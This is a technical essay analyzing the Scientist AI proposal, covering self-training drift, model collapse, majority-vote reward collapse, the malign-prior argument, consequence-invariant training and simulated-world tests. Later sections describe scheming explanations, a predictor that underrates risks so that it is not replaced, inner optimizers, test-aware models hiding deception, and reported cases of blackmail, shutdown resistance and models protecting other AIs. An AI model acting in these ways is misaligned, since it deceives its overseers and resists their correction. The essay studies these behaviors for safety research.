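Suppose a scorer has one batch result from each of 10,000 bakeries, and 27% of the batches failed. Each bakery has either a faulty thermostat, which ruins 30% of batches, or old yeast, which ruins 20%. The scorer starts with a prior of 0.50 for the thermostat. Its posterior is 0.60 where the batch failed and 0.47 where it succeeded. The average across all the bakeries is 0.503, which becomes the new prior. After several hundred rounds, the prior settles at 0.70. This is the correct share of bakeries with faulty thermostats, because 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30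 × 0.20 = 0.27, and retraining reaches it without anyone checking which fault each bakery has.

However, the method relies on the likelihoods. A scorer that assigns a 45% failure rate to faulty thermostats settles at 0.28 instead, which fits the 27% equally well (0.28 × 0.45 + 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.27). If retraining can also change the failure rates, countless combinations fit the records, and the scorer's starting point determines which one it reaches.

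EM also misleads when there is only one case to learn from. If the only data are six failures in 20 batches at one bakery, each retraining counts the same failures again, as in the earlier example where the thermostat's probability rose from 0.64 to 0.76. Each round multiplies the odds for the thermostat by 1.76. After nine retrainings they are about 280 to 1, the same as for 60 failures in 200 real batches. A Bayesian calculation avoids this by starting from the original prior every time.

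Hu and colleagues ran one round of EM on film reviews, fine-tuning the language model on the trained sampler's reasons and the correct labels. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labeled examples and from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50, but fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20. People supplied the labels, so the model learned only partly from its own reasons, and a single round is too short for errors to build up.

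### The loop inside Scientist AI

Scientist AI has a similar loop, because its Predictor learns partly from unobserved statements whose truth values it supplied itself. Whether this loop is sound depends on how often it counts each record. In the earlier example, the baker's remark raised the probability that the thermostat is fine from 0.36 to 0.46. Training normally goes through a dataset many times, and a second update on the same remark would raise it to 0.56. The requirement that only the true posterior minimizes the objective rules out this double counting in theory, since the posterior counts the remark once. A working version would need a training method that keeps the original prior in place, which plain EM does not do.

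### Two toy cases of drift

Drift can also occur without any observations. Suppose the scorer gives the thermostat a probability p of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. The sampler writes n explanations, and developers retrain the scorer until its probability equals the share that name the thermostat. Call the new probability p′. Then:

average of p′ = p

average of p′(1 − p′) = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

The first line holds because sampling errors average to zero. The second follows because the share varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. Twice p(1 − p) is the chance that two sampled explanations differ, so it measures diversity. Average diversity halves after 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, and after about 6,900 rounds with 10,000.

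Eventually every sample gives the same explanation, which is the thermostat in 60% of runs and the yeast in 40%, whatever the actual cause. If the original 0.60 was calibrated, the explanation the scorer ends up certain of is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas always choosing the thermostat would be right 60% of the time. Rare explanations disappear first. An explanation with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once it is absent, this kind of retraining never restores it.

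The drift is much faster if the scorer's belief also determines how much each sample counts. The sampler already writes explanations in proportion to p. Weighting each one by p again gives:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)]²

| Rounds | Average diversity left with 100 plain samples per round | Odds with reweighted samples | Probability with reweighted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
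| 1 | 99% | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 98% | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 97% | 26 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 96% | 657 | 0.998 |

The scorer would need results from about 216 more batches to justify that increase. The squaring also magnifies any initial error. A correct scorer that starts at odds of 1.76 to 1 for the thermostat reaches about 8,200 to 1 in four rounds, while a scorer with the one-nat error starts at 0.65 to 1 and reaches about 1,100 to 1 against it.

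Reinforcement learning can produce the same squaring. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training with the penalty of strength β described earlier, but measured from the current model instead of the starting one. If the reward is the model's own log probability, the target raises the odds between two answers to the power 1 + 1/β, which squares them when β is 1. *PowerFlow* takes its probabilities from a fixed base model, so it sharpens them only once.

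### Training on generated data

In both toy cases the scorer drifts towards certainty. It instead drifts back to its prior if each new scorer starts from the original prior and learns only from data that the previous scorer generated. Cognitive scientists call this process iterated learning, and Zhu and Griffiths used it to recover GPT-4's priors.

Suppose the first scorer is given the six real failures and samples an explanation from its posterior, which gives the thermostat 0.64. A program then simulates 20 batches under that explanation, and the next scorer is given only those. As this repeats, the chance that a scorer samples the thermostat falls from 0.64 to 0.53, 0.51 and then 0.50, its prior probability. After three generations, the real failures have no influence left. The chain stays at the prior once it gets there, because if an explanation is drawn from the prior and data are simulated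 from it, an explanation sampled from the resulting posterior also follows the prior.

Model collapse is a related problem in networks that generate text or images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits the concept to Shumailov and colleagues. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data as each model trains on the previous model's output. Plain resampling, which loses rare explanations first, is a simple version of model collapse.

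Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurs when generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. To see why in the toy case, suppose developers keep the first 100 examples, add 100 samples each round and retrain on everything. The round that brings the collection to j hundred examples removes only 1/(100 × j²) of the diversity, so the total loss stays below 1%, however many rounds follow. This is still disputed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even with mixed data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

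Real data protect less against overconfidence when the samples are reweighted. Suppose half of every training set comes from bakeries where someone inspected the oven, and 60% of those had a faulty thermostat. The other half consists of reweighted samples. The scorer's probability of a faulty thermostat then settles at 0.75. At that probability the odds are 3 to 1, and reweighting squares them to 9 to 1, so 90% of the reweighted half has a faulty thermostat. Averaging 0.60 and 0.90 gives 0.75 again. The inspections keep the probability from rising to 1, but it stays above the 0.60 found by inspection.

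Inspections that find the actual cause of a failed batch are scarce. When a language model is retrained on generated text, keeping the real text it was first trained on directly preserves what the model might forget, because both are the same kind of data. But a log of failed batches doesn't record their causes, so keeping it constrains the scorer only through the scorer's own estimates of how likely each cause is to produce those failures.

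### Models trained on their own answers

Researchers have run loops like these on math problems, where they can check the model's scores against the correct answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. The model's accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of three training sets, this method matched training with correct answers.

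On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This made agreement nearly perfect, since repeating one answer was the easiest way to earn the reward.

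He and colleagues tested five such rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. All of them first improved accuracy and later reduced it. Even with the most stable settings they could find, majority voting collapsed after around 1,000 steps. The way training went wrong depended on the reward:

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
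| Self-certainty (how far next-token probabilities are from uniform) | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability of the whole solution | Very short solutions |
| Average log probability per token | Repeated text |
| Low uncertainty about each next token | Repeated text |

They also trained the model on individual problems, which shows the sharpening without interference from other problems. In four of these runs, the share of the most common answer rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. In another test, training changed whether the model's main answer was correct on only three of 25 problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the model's most probable answer towards certainty, whether or not it is correct.

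Whether training stays stable depends heavily on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics stayed stable with majority voting as the reward, and only on math problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

All these models are small by current standards, and a stronger one may take longer to collapse. But math problems are a favorable setting because, unlike free-text explanations, each has one short answer that a program can compare across samples.

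### Separate errors and shared errors

Sharpening on single problems does not explain why the model ends up giving one answer to all of them. The number of problems also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps when the model was trained on up to 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved accuracy on other problems.

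Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model. Each of N problems has its own parameter, and one shared parameter moves all the answers in the same direction, as a general liking for short answers would. Each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, so more problems mean slower sharpening. The shared parameter collects signal from all of them, so a small shared bias has longer to grow before the individual answers become firm. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when:

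λ² × N × G > about 2.6

Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. If the model initially gives its preferred answer to each problem 62% of the time and votes with three samples, G is 0.51, and with λ at 0.1 the limit is about 500 problems. In the simplified model, a shared bias dies out at any N if the initial confidence is above 79%. Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back.

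Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make the best case for self-training in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, and their case also depends on whether errors are shared. They compared how majority labels and correct labels would change a model's weights. Averaged over many problems, the two changes pointed in the same direction in all five models they tested, although many majority answers were wrong. Most errors were specific to one problem and canceled out.

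They then corrupted correct labels on purpose. Each figure below is the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means partly the opposite direction.

| Share of labels changed | Changed at random | Changed by a shared rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

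(Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.)

A language model that scores explanations is likely to make errors, such as its bias against long texts, that retraining would reinforce instead of averaging out.

Even on math problems, the agreement holds only for single updates. After 20 steps, training on majority labels had raised the share of problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels had raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive updates added up slightly faster than independent errors would. Their training runs were too short to show the collapse seen in longer experiments.

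### What keeps the loop stable

The simplest protection against drift is to include the same real dataset in every round and apply it to the original prior. The bakery's posterior then returns to 0.64 each time, instead of rising to odds of 280 to 1 or falling to 0.50. Any errors in the prior and the likelihoods remain.

Freezing the scorer also helps, but it may not be enough. The next table uses the earlier case again, where the odds start at 1.5, the reward is a log probability and β is 1.

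| What stays fixed | Odds after one round | Odds after four rounds | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.25 | 657 | Certainty |
| The scorer | 2.25 | 7.6 | Certainty, more slowly |
| The scorer and the model from which the penalty measures distance | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If only the scorer is held fixed, each round still multiplies the odds by 1.5. Holding the reference model fixed as well stops the drift after one round.

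Shafayat and colleagues collected majority answers from the original model once and trained on those frozen labels. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels, and accuracy was comparable. Wilson and colleagues partly disagree, having found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as updated ones but produced much less of the correct update. They may both be right, since the first result concerns accuracy over a whole run and the second concerns individual updates. If so, frozen labels would make training safer but slower to correct the model.

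Fresh evidence, such as the outcome of a forecast, can correct errors that repeated use of old records cannot, but it has to outweigh the drift. If the odds for a wrong explanation have reached 657 to 1, squaring them again adds 6.5 nats in its favor, which would take about 230 correctly scored batches to offset. New data are therefore far more effective if developers stop the self-reinforcement first.

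Preserving diversity keeps rival explanations available in case new evidence supports them. Drawing more samples per round slows the random loss of diversity, and a bonus for varied answers can stop the model from answering every problem the same way. In Ding's neural network, however, the bonus only moved the instability to another shared direction, and accuracy still fell. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks answers to a question against answers to a rephrased version. Its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of plain majority voting fell sharply. Like averaging over paraphrases, this method catches only errors that depend on wording.

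Developers can also stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their correct answers, and accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets. This check relies on answers that don't come from the model. For explanations, the equivalent would be a set of bakeries where someone had found the actual cause.

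Scientist AI's specification guards against circularity within a training run by keeping the dataset fixed and excluding the effects of the Predictor's answers. But Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to the dataset for the next run. By then, people may have repeated the first Predictor's answers in articles and reports. Unless the next Predictor recognized that these repetitions shared a source, it would count the same answer as evidence many times.

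## Whether the scorer could become a hidden strategic agent

Unlike the errors described so far, a strategic agent's errors would have a purpose, because the agent would choose probabilities for their effect on people. This could happen in two ways.

In the first, the agent is part of an explanation. Suppose one explanation for the bakery's records is that a schemer writes them all. The schemer keeps them accurate until the owner asks whether the oven is safe to leave on overnight, then answers yes whether or not it is. If this false explanation gets most of the posterior probability, even a scorer that works as intended will repeat the schemer's answer.

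In the second case, the scorer is the agent. It is strategic if it gives the thermostat 0.39 to get the owner to throw out the yeast, and mistaken if it gives 0.39 because it has the failure rate wrong. A single answer can't distinguish the two, because the number is the same either way.

### Explanations that contain a schemer

Paul Christiano raised the first threat in 2016 for an idealized predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, a description-length prior over all computer programs that could have produced the data. Scientist AI's designers replied in 2025 that explanations containing an agent are penalized in two ways. Describing the agent and its goals takes extra bits, and ten extra bits lower the prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Adding an agent also tends to make an explanation fit the data less well, partly because a network that has to work out the agent's plans has less computation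 left for other predictions.

The first penalty does not grow with evidence. The schemer's records match the honest explanation's predictions so far, so each record has a likelihood ratio of 1. The honest explanation stays 1,024 times as probable as the scheming one, whether there are 20 records or 20 million.

The second penalty can grow very large. An explanation that loses 0.001 nats per record loses 1,000 nats over a million records. But a schemer who wants to be trusted has good reason to predict past records correctly, and if it does, this penalty stays at zero until it acts.

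The prior penalty also applies to each explanation separately. If there are 300 versions of the schemer, each with a different aim, and each needs ten extra bits, together they get 23% of the posterior. That share is still too small to hide a serious danger from a guardrail that averages over explanations. If the true risk of a fire is 5% and every schemer explanation assigns it zero probability, the average falls below 1% only when the schemers have more than 80% of the posterior.

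As a further defense, Scientist AI requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with a past event. This excludes a schemer that starts lying on a certain date, but not one that has always followed the rule "lie when enough is at stake" if nothing important enough has come up yet.

### Whether an agent costs extra bits

The ten-bit calculation treats the schemer as an addition to an honest explanation. Christiano's argument concerns programs that are different from the start, and some of these could be shorter than the honest one. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops it roughly as follows:

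1. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few fixed rules, already produces very rich patterns.
2. Agents with preferences may well arise somewhere in such a universe.
3. Some of them work out that people elsewhere use this prior to make decisions.
4. They arrange part of their own universe so that it reproduces those people's data, and later changes the predictions in the agents' favor.

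The honest program needs bits for the laws of our universe and for the place in it where our data come from. The schemers' program needs bits for their laws, for the place they control and for the choice of whose data to imitate. With invented numbers:

| Part of the program | Honest | Schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 300 bits | 250 bits |
| Where to read the data | 120 bits | 40 bits |
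| Whose data to imitate | none | 100 bits |
| Total | 420 bits | 390 bits |

Here the schemers' program is 30 bits shorter than the honest one, which makes it about a billion times as probable. If choosing whose data to imitate took 140 bits instead of 100, it would be 1,024 times less probable than the honest one. Nobody knows the real figures. The forum comment *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests that the agents might make this choice with fewer bits by sampling civilizations that use such a prior, then favoring those whose predictions are most valuable to corrupt.

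*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the count also depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages would normally be much longer than ten bits, so changing the language can cancel a ten-bit penalty. Everyday English is a poor choice because it can describe a schemer very briefly, as in "someone wants us to believe this".

The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. It is then unclear how they would search for universes where people rely on it. A commenter replies that understanding a calculation well enough to influence it often takes far less power than carrying it out. This seems right in general, but it doesn't show that the agents could find us.

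Another objection is that a good prior should take simulations seriously. If the evidence really favors the view that someone is simulating us and may interfere, we should believe it too, and there has been no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* says this was once a reason for its writer's skepticism, but that the writer has since partly given it up.

For a trained network, limited computation is probably the better protection. No network can simulate a universe from its laws up to the evolution of agents, and networks tend to underrate explanations they cannot work through. But this bias gives little protection against the schemer in the bakery, whose behavior up to now is easy to predict.

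Bengio and colleagues add that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If it gave such an agent significant probability, it would predict the harm the agent would do, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. They also expect people to find the agent by asking the system how it explains the data. The point about harm holds if the explanation depicts the saboteur as dangerous. But under the schemer explanation, the oven is safe overnight, so the guardrail would not withhold anything.

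### Training that ignores consequences

Scientist AI addresses the second threat through consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the Predictor's deployed answers. Training may penalize the Predictor for explaining the six recorded failures badly, but it may not reward the Predictor because the owner liked a forecast or because the forecast came true after the owner acted on it. Developers also may not compare saved versions of the network by how well their answers turned out after release.

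Bengio told 80,000 Hours that older proposals for a question-answering "oracle" were flawed because they assumed people would train it by rewarding accurate predictions in the future. Such a system could gain by misleading people now, for instance to obtain more computing power or make the world easier to predict.

The Predictor still has to learn about consequences, because the guardrail relies on predictions of what would happen if the system released a given answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest training beliefs about the past and predictions about the future with separate parts of the loss. The first part would train the beliefs from the records. The second would train the predictions from those beliefs, while the training program blocks any gradient from flowing back into the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analyzed whether this method satisfies their formal definition.

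The formal definition is a symmetry condition. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers after any relabeling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged.

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The system forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A Predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +10 can steer it there with only correct forecasts, by giving 75% whenever the marker is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

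Requiring forecasts to stay consistent when left and right are swapped rules this out. If the forecast at +5 is a 75% chance of moving right, the forecast at −5 must be a 75% chance of moving left, which is a 25% chance of moving right. The Predictor aiming for +10 gives a 75% chance of moving right at both points, so it violates the symmetry. A Predictor that pulls the marker towards zero satisfies the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only outcomes that some symmetry maps to different, equally likely ones.

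### The safety theorem

Training that ignores consequences could still produce a strategic Predictor by accident. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues puts an upper bound on the chance of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the log odds of a specified harm, compared with never answering, by more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, a 1% risk of a bakery fire could rise to about 1.1% without the Predictor counting as dangerous.

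The theorem groups Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of training loss. At every step of training:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band, among randomly initialized networks.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share within each band after training is at most C_bad times R_shell, so the average over bands is too. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small.

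The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

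They also give a geometric version. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. The Predictor is dangerous if at least a share v of the arrow's squared length lies in those m dimensions. In the isotropic case, where every direction is equally likely, the average share is m/d. Their bound on the dangerous share is:

exp[−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d)], with D(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

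With 10,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, and a threshold of 0.01, D is 0.01407 and the bound is about e⁻⁷⁰, or 3 × 10⁻³¹.

The two arguments of D in this formula are in the wrong order. The exact probability in this case is the chance of getting at most 4 heads in 4,999 tosses of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. That is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, far above the supposed upper limit. Swapping the arguments gives a valid bound of about e⁻³⁴, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

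| Share of squared error that makes a Predictor dangerous | Bound from the printed formula | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 times the average) | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.5% (5 times) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2% (twice) | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Dangerous Predictors remain extremely rare in the first row, but there is less room for other effects. The full version of the bound adds three terms to the exponent: one for a biased initialization, one for the number of different patterns that would cause the harm, and one for how much training favors them. If these add up to 30, the printed formula gives a negligible e⁻⁴⁰, while the corrected one gives about 2.5%.

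### When harmful errors share a cause

Both calculations fail if one cause produces many of the harmful errors. Suppose one network in 100 has a general blind spot for gradual manipulation. Such a network misjudges all 10,000 chatbot messages for the same reason, so the dangerous share is at least 1% instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

In the geometric version, suppose one direction represents underrating or overrating every harm at once, and networks vary ten times as much along it as along any other. With the same 10,000 dimensions and threshold, about 31% of networks have a large enough error in that direction. Half of these, or about 16% of all networks, underrate harm.

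Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which a network can vary with little effect on its loss. Neural networks have traits that affect many answers together, such as the preference for short texts that caused collapse in self-training. Assuming that errors are independent is therefore a poor default, even when the network has no goals.

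Training could also strengthen a shared trait, which would raise C_bad, because a trait can make a Predictor dangerous and also lower its loss in the short run. For example, a habit of calling things safe lowers the loss if most of the training questions are about safe things. This weakens the argument that C_bad is small, which is that training carries no signal that identifies dangerous Predictors and so could favor them only by accident.

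### What is proved and what is assumed

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| The training objective has the posterior as its only minimum | Required, with no worked-out objective yet |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Required, but hard to verify from a network's answers |
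| R_shell is small | Argued from geometry, not established for any particular harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the missing training signal, untested |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Nobody chose the prior or the data in order to steer the system | Assumed |

Only the assumption that the exact posterior is safe protects against the first threat. The theorem limits harmful departures from the posterior, so it does not help if a schemer explanation dominates the posterior, because a perfect Predictor would then repeat the schemer's answers.

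The same assumption covers risks that accumulate across answers. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but the limit on danger applies to a whole deployment. If 100 answers each raise the log odds of a fire by 0.01, together they can raise a 1% risk to 2.7%. Bengio and colleagues leave the rules for dividing up a total risk budget to later work.

R_shell matters most in the bands with very low loss, where training is supposed to end, but it is difficult to estimate there. A network in those bands has to model people, plans and deception in detail. Bengio said on 80,000 Hours that not much evil could come from a randomly initialized network. That is true of typical random networks, which predict almost nothing well, but it may not be true of networks with very low loss. Random sampling practically never produces such a network, so nobody can count how many of them would be dangerous.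 The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm it.

In the interview, Bengio also made the result sound more settled than it is. He said that noise injected during training is one of the properties that secure the guarantee, but according to the paper, the effect of noise on C_bad still needs study. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) more cautiously calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it excludes misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

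### Questions with no defined answer

The requirement of a single correct posterior has a gap. The probability of y given x is:

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

If x is impossible, the conditional probability given x is zero divided by zero. Suppose someone asks how likely a fire is, given that all 20 batches succeeded. The log shows that six failed, so any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the posterior. Training doesn't favor any of these answers, so a strategic scorer could use such questions to influence people without increasing its loss.

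Bengio and colleagues state that the posterior gives a unique answer only when the condition has a positive probability. Their objective can therefore have a unique minimum only if the permitted questions exclude impossible conditions. A guardrail could reject such questions, but recognizing one may take a long chain of deduction, and the Predictor would often have to make that judgment.

Very improbable conditions cause a similar problem in practice. Suppose x has a probability of one in a billion, and x together with a fire has a probability of 0.2 in a billion. The correct probability of a fire given x is then 20%. An error of 0.2 billionths in the joint probability changes it to 0% or 40%, and training would do little to correct an error that small. Safety questions often concern rare circumstances, so the specification's minimum weight on questions about harm matters.

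The formal treatment also does not fully cover the guardrail's questions, which concern what would happen if the system released an answer. Releasing an answer is an intervention in the world, and Bengio and colleagues note that their formal language does not yet include interventions, although the definition of a dangerous Predictor depends on them.

### Whether a predictor can avoid being an agent

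Critics of Scientist AI argue that its design requires a sharper distinction between predicting and acting than exists. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if a program plays each top-rated move, the system plays chess without any change to the network's weights. Likewise, a program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action.

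Bengio accepts this and told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to build agents on top of the Predictor in roughly this way, with a guardrail that estimates harm. The important difference is that a strategic scorer's answers depend on how people will react to them. If the owner starts doing the opposite of whatever the system recommends, a strategic scorer has a reason to change its answer about the thermostat, while a disinterested one doesn't because the thermostat's state is the same. Developers could test for this by varying what they tell the system about how people will use its answer, while keeping the question and evidence fixed. A scorer that recognizes the test could still pass it.

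A harder objection is that a network may develop an inner optimizer, a process that pursues its own goal even though training never rewarded that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that at zero loss the Predictor equals the posterior, so an inner optimizer could not affect its answers. While the loss is above zero, an inner optimizer would have to distort many safety answers consistently, which they expect to be rare. That expectation amounts to claiming that R_shell and C_bad are small, so the reply depends on the arguments that both are small.

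The guardrail provides no independent check here, because its estimates of harm come from the same Predictor. A strategic Predictor could understate the risk of its own answers. Scientist AI is more of an external check when it monitors a different company's model. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that even a less intelligent monitor could help if developers had built it very differently.

### Strategic behavior in trained models

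Experiments have already produced strategic behavior in language models. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on blackmail and self-preservation by Claude 4 in simulations. They also cite a 2026 paper by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some frontier models resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem studied models that recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior.

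Models may even be able to detect when they are being trained. Another 2026 paper that Bengio and colleagues cite found that language models can detect noise in their own activations and dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Detecting these disturbances is still far from using them to deceive anyone.

These findings come mostly from models that developers trained to act and to please people. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he blames both reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, and pretraining, which teaches them to imitate people, including people's drive to survive. He points to models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Rewards don't obviously explain that behavior, but a person might do the same to protect other people. If he is right, removing reinforcement learning is not enough, and recording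 text as claims by named sources has to prevent the imitation.

The Predictor can answer directly, with no written steps, so it matters how much a model can work out without writing it down. The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues showed that information can influence an answer without appearing in the written reasoning. But unwritten reasoning has limits, since the models that Filbry and colleagues tested in Twenty Questions soon departed from Bayes' rule when they answered without writing anything out.

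Limits on unwritten reasoning make elaborate secret plans harder, though these limits will probably loosen as models get stronger. But a simple strategy needs very little reasoning. For example, a scorer could apply the rule "underrate any risk that would lead people to replace this network" to each question separately. Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers, but its weights could still encode a fixed rule that every copy of the network would apply in the same way.

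Some of the evidence therefore applies to a predictor trained without reinforcement. It would need to understand deception to explain what deceptive people write, and its training text would include descriptions of AI systems and how people test them. It would have the relevant abilities, but training would never reward it for using them to get a result. Experiments on current models cannot show whether removing that reward is enough to prevent a hidden strategic agent, since nobody has yet trained a large model with the Scientist AI objective.

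They apply much more directly to the version LawZero plans to try first, which fine-tunes an existing model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this would lose the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. He still considers fine-tuning worth trying, and hopes to show that measured deception falls as it continues. But measured deception could also fall if the model recognizes tests and gets better at hiding its deception.

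## Tests in artificial worlds where the true explanation is known

In a simulated bakery, the experimenter writes the program that makes batches of bread fail, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. Nobody can compute it for a real bakery, because nobody knows every way a batch can fail. Any difference between the exact posterior and the system's answer is an error, whether accidental or strategic. Because the exact posterior comes from the program rather than the scorer, the test is an external anchor, but only for questions about the simulated world.

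### The test protocol

1. The experimenter chooses the explanations, their prior and the probability of each observation under each explanation.
2. A program draws one explanation from the prior and simulates observations from it.
3. The system receives the observations, but not the explanation, and outputs a posterior.
4. The program computes the exact posterior from the experimenter's numbers.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 in thousands of simulated worlds and compares the two posteriors.

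The test has to compare the system's output with the exact posterior, not just with the true explanation, because even a perfect system will sometimes favor the wrong explanation. After six failures in 20 batches, a perfect system assigns a probability of 0.64 to a faulty thermostat, and the thermostat works properly in 36% of such bakeries.

The experimenter also decides what information the system starts with. The test covers only the calculation if the prompt includes the failure rates, but it also covers learning if the system has to learn those rates from a log of simulated batches.

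Suppose a scorer should have learned from such a log that a faulty thermostat ruins 30% of batches, but it learned 45%. Half of the simulated bakeries have a faulty thermostat and half have old yeast.

| Failures in 20 batches | Share of simulated bakeries | Exact posterior for the thermostat | Scorer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
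| 7 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 7% | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The KL divergence between the exact posterior and the scorer's averages 0.26 nats over all the bakeries. The scorer is also badly calibrated, since 51% of the bakeries where it outputs 0.17 have a faulty thermostat. A test that used only bakeries with seven or eight failures would have made the scorer look fairly good.

The program should also count the explanations that the sampler misses. Suppose damp flour is a third possible explanation, as likely as each of the others before any evidence. A sampler that never generates it misses 0.36 of the exact posterior probability after six failures.

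Many studies check only whether a system finds the true explanation. Zhang and colleagues did this with their digit-sum rule. Their VPP-MH method leaves out the prior when deciding whether to accept a revision, so they say it samples only approximately from the posterior. Their accuracy figures do not show how close the approximation is, but a test in a world with a short list of possible rules would, because the exact posterior could be computed for comparison.

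The protocol could also test the claim by Bengio and colleagues that Scientist AI becomes more accurate with more computation. Experimenters could train the system with increasing amounts of computation and see whether its distance from the exact posterior keeps shrinking or levels off above zero.

### Simulation-based calibration

In larger worlds, step 4 becomes impossible because there are too many explanations to add up. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for statistical software, simulation-based calibration, that requires only the ability to simulate.

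Suppose the unknown is an oven's temperature. A program draws a true temperature from the prior and simulates thermometer readings. The system draws nine samples from its posterior, and the program counts how many are below the true temperature. If the posterior is exact, the true temperature behaves like a tenth sample, so each count from 0 to 9 should come up in 10% of the simulations.

The shape of the histogram of counts indicates what is wrong:

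| Histogram | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| Flat | No error detected |
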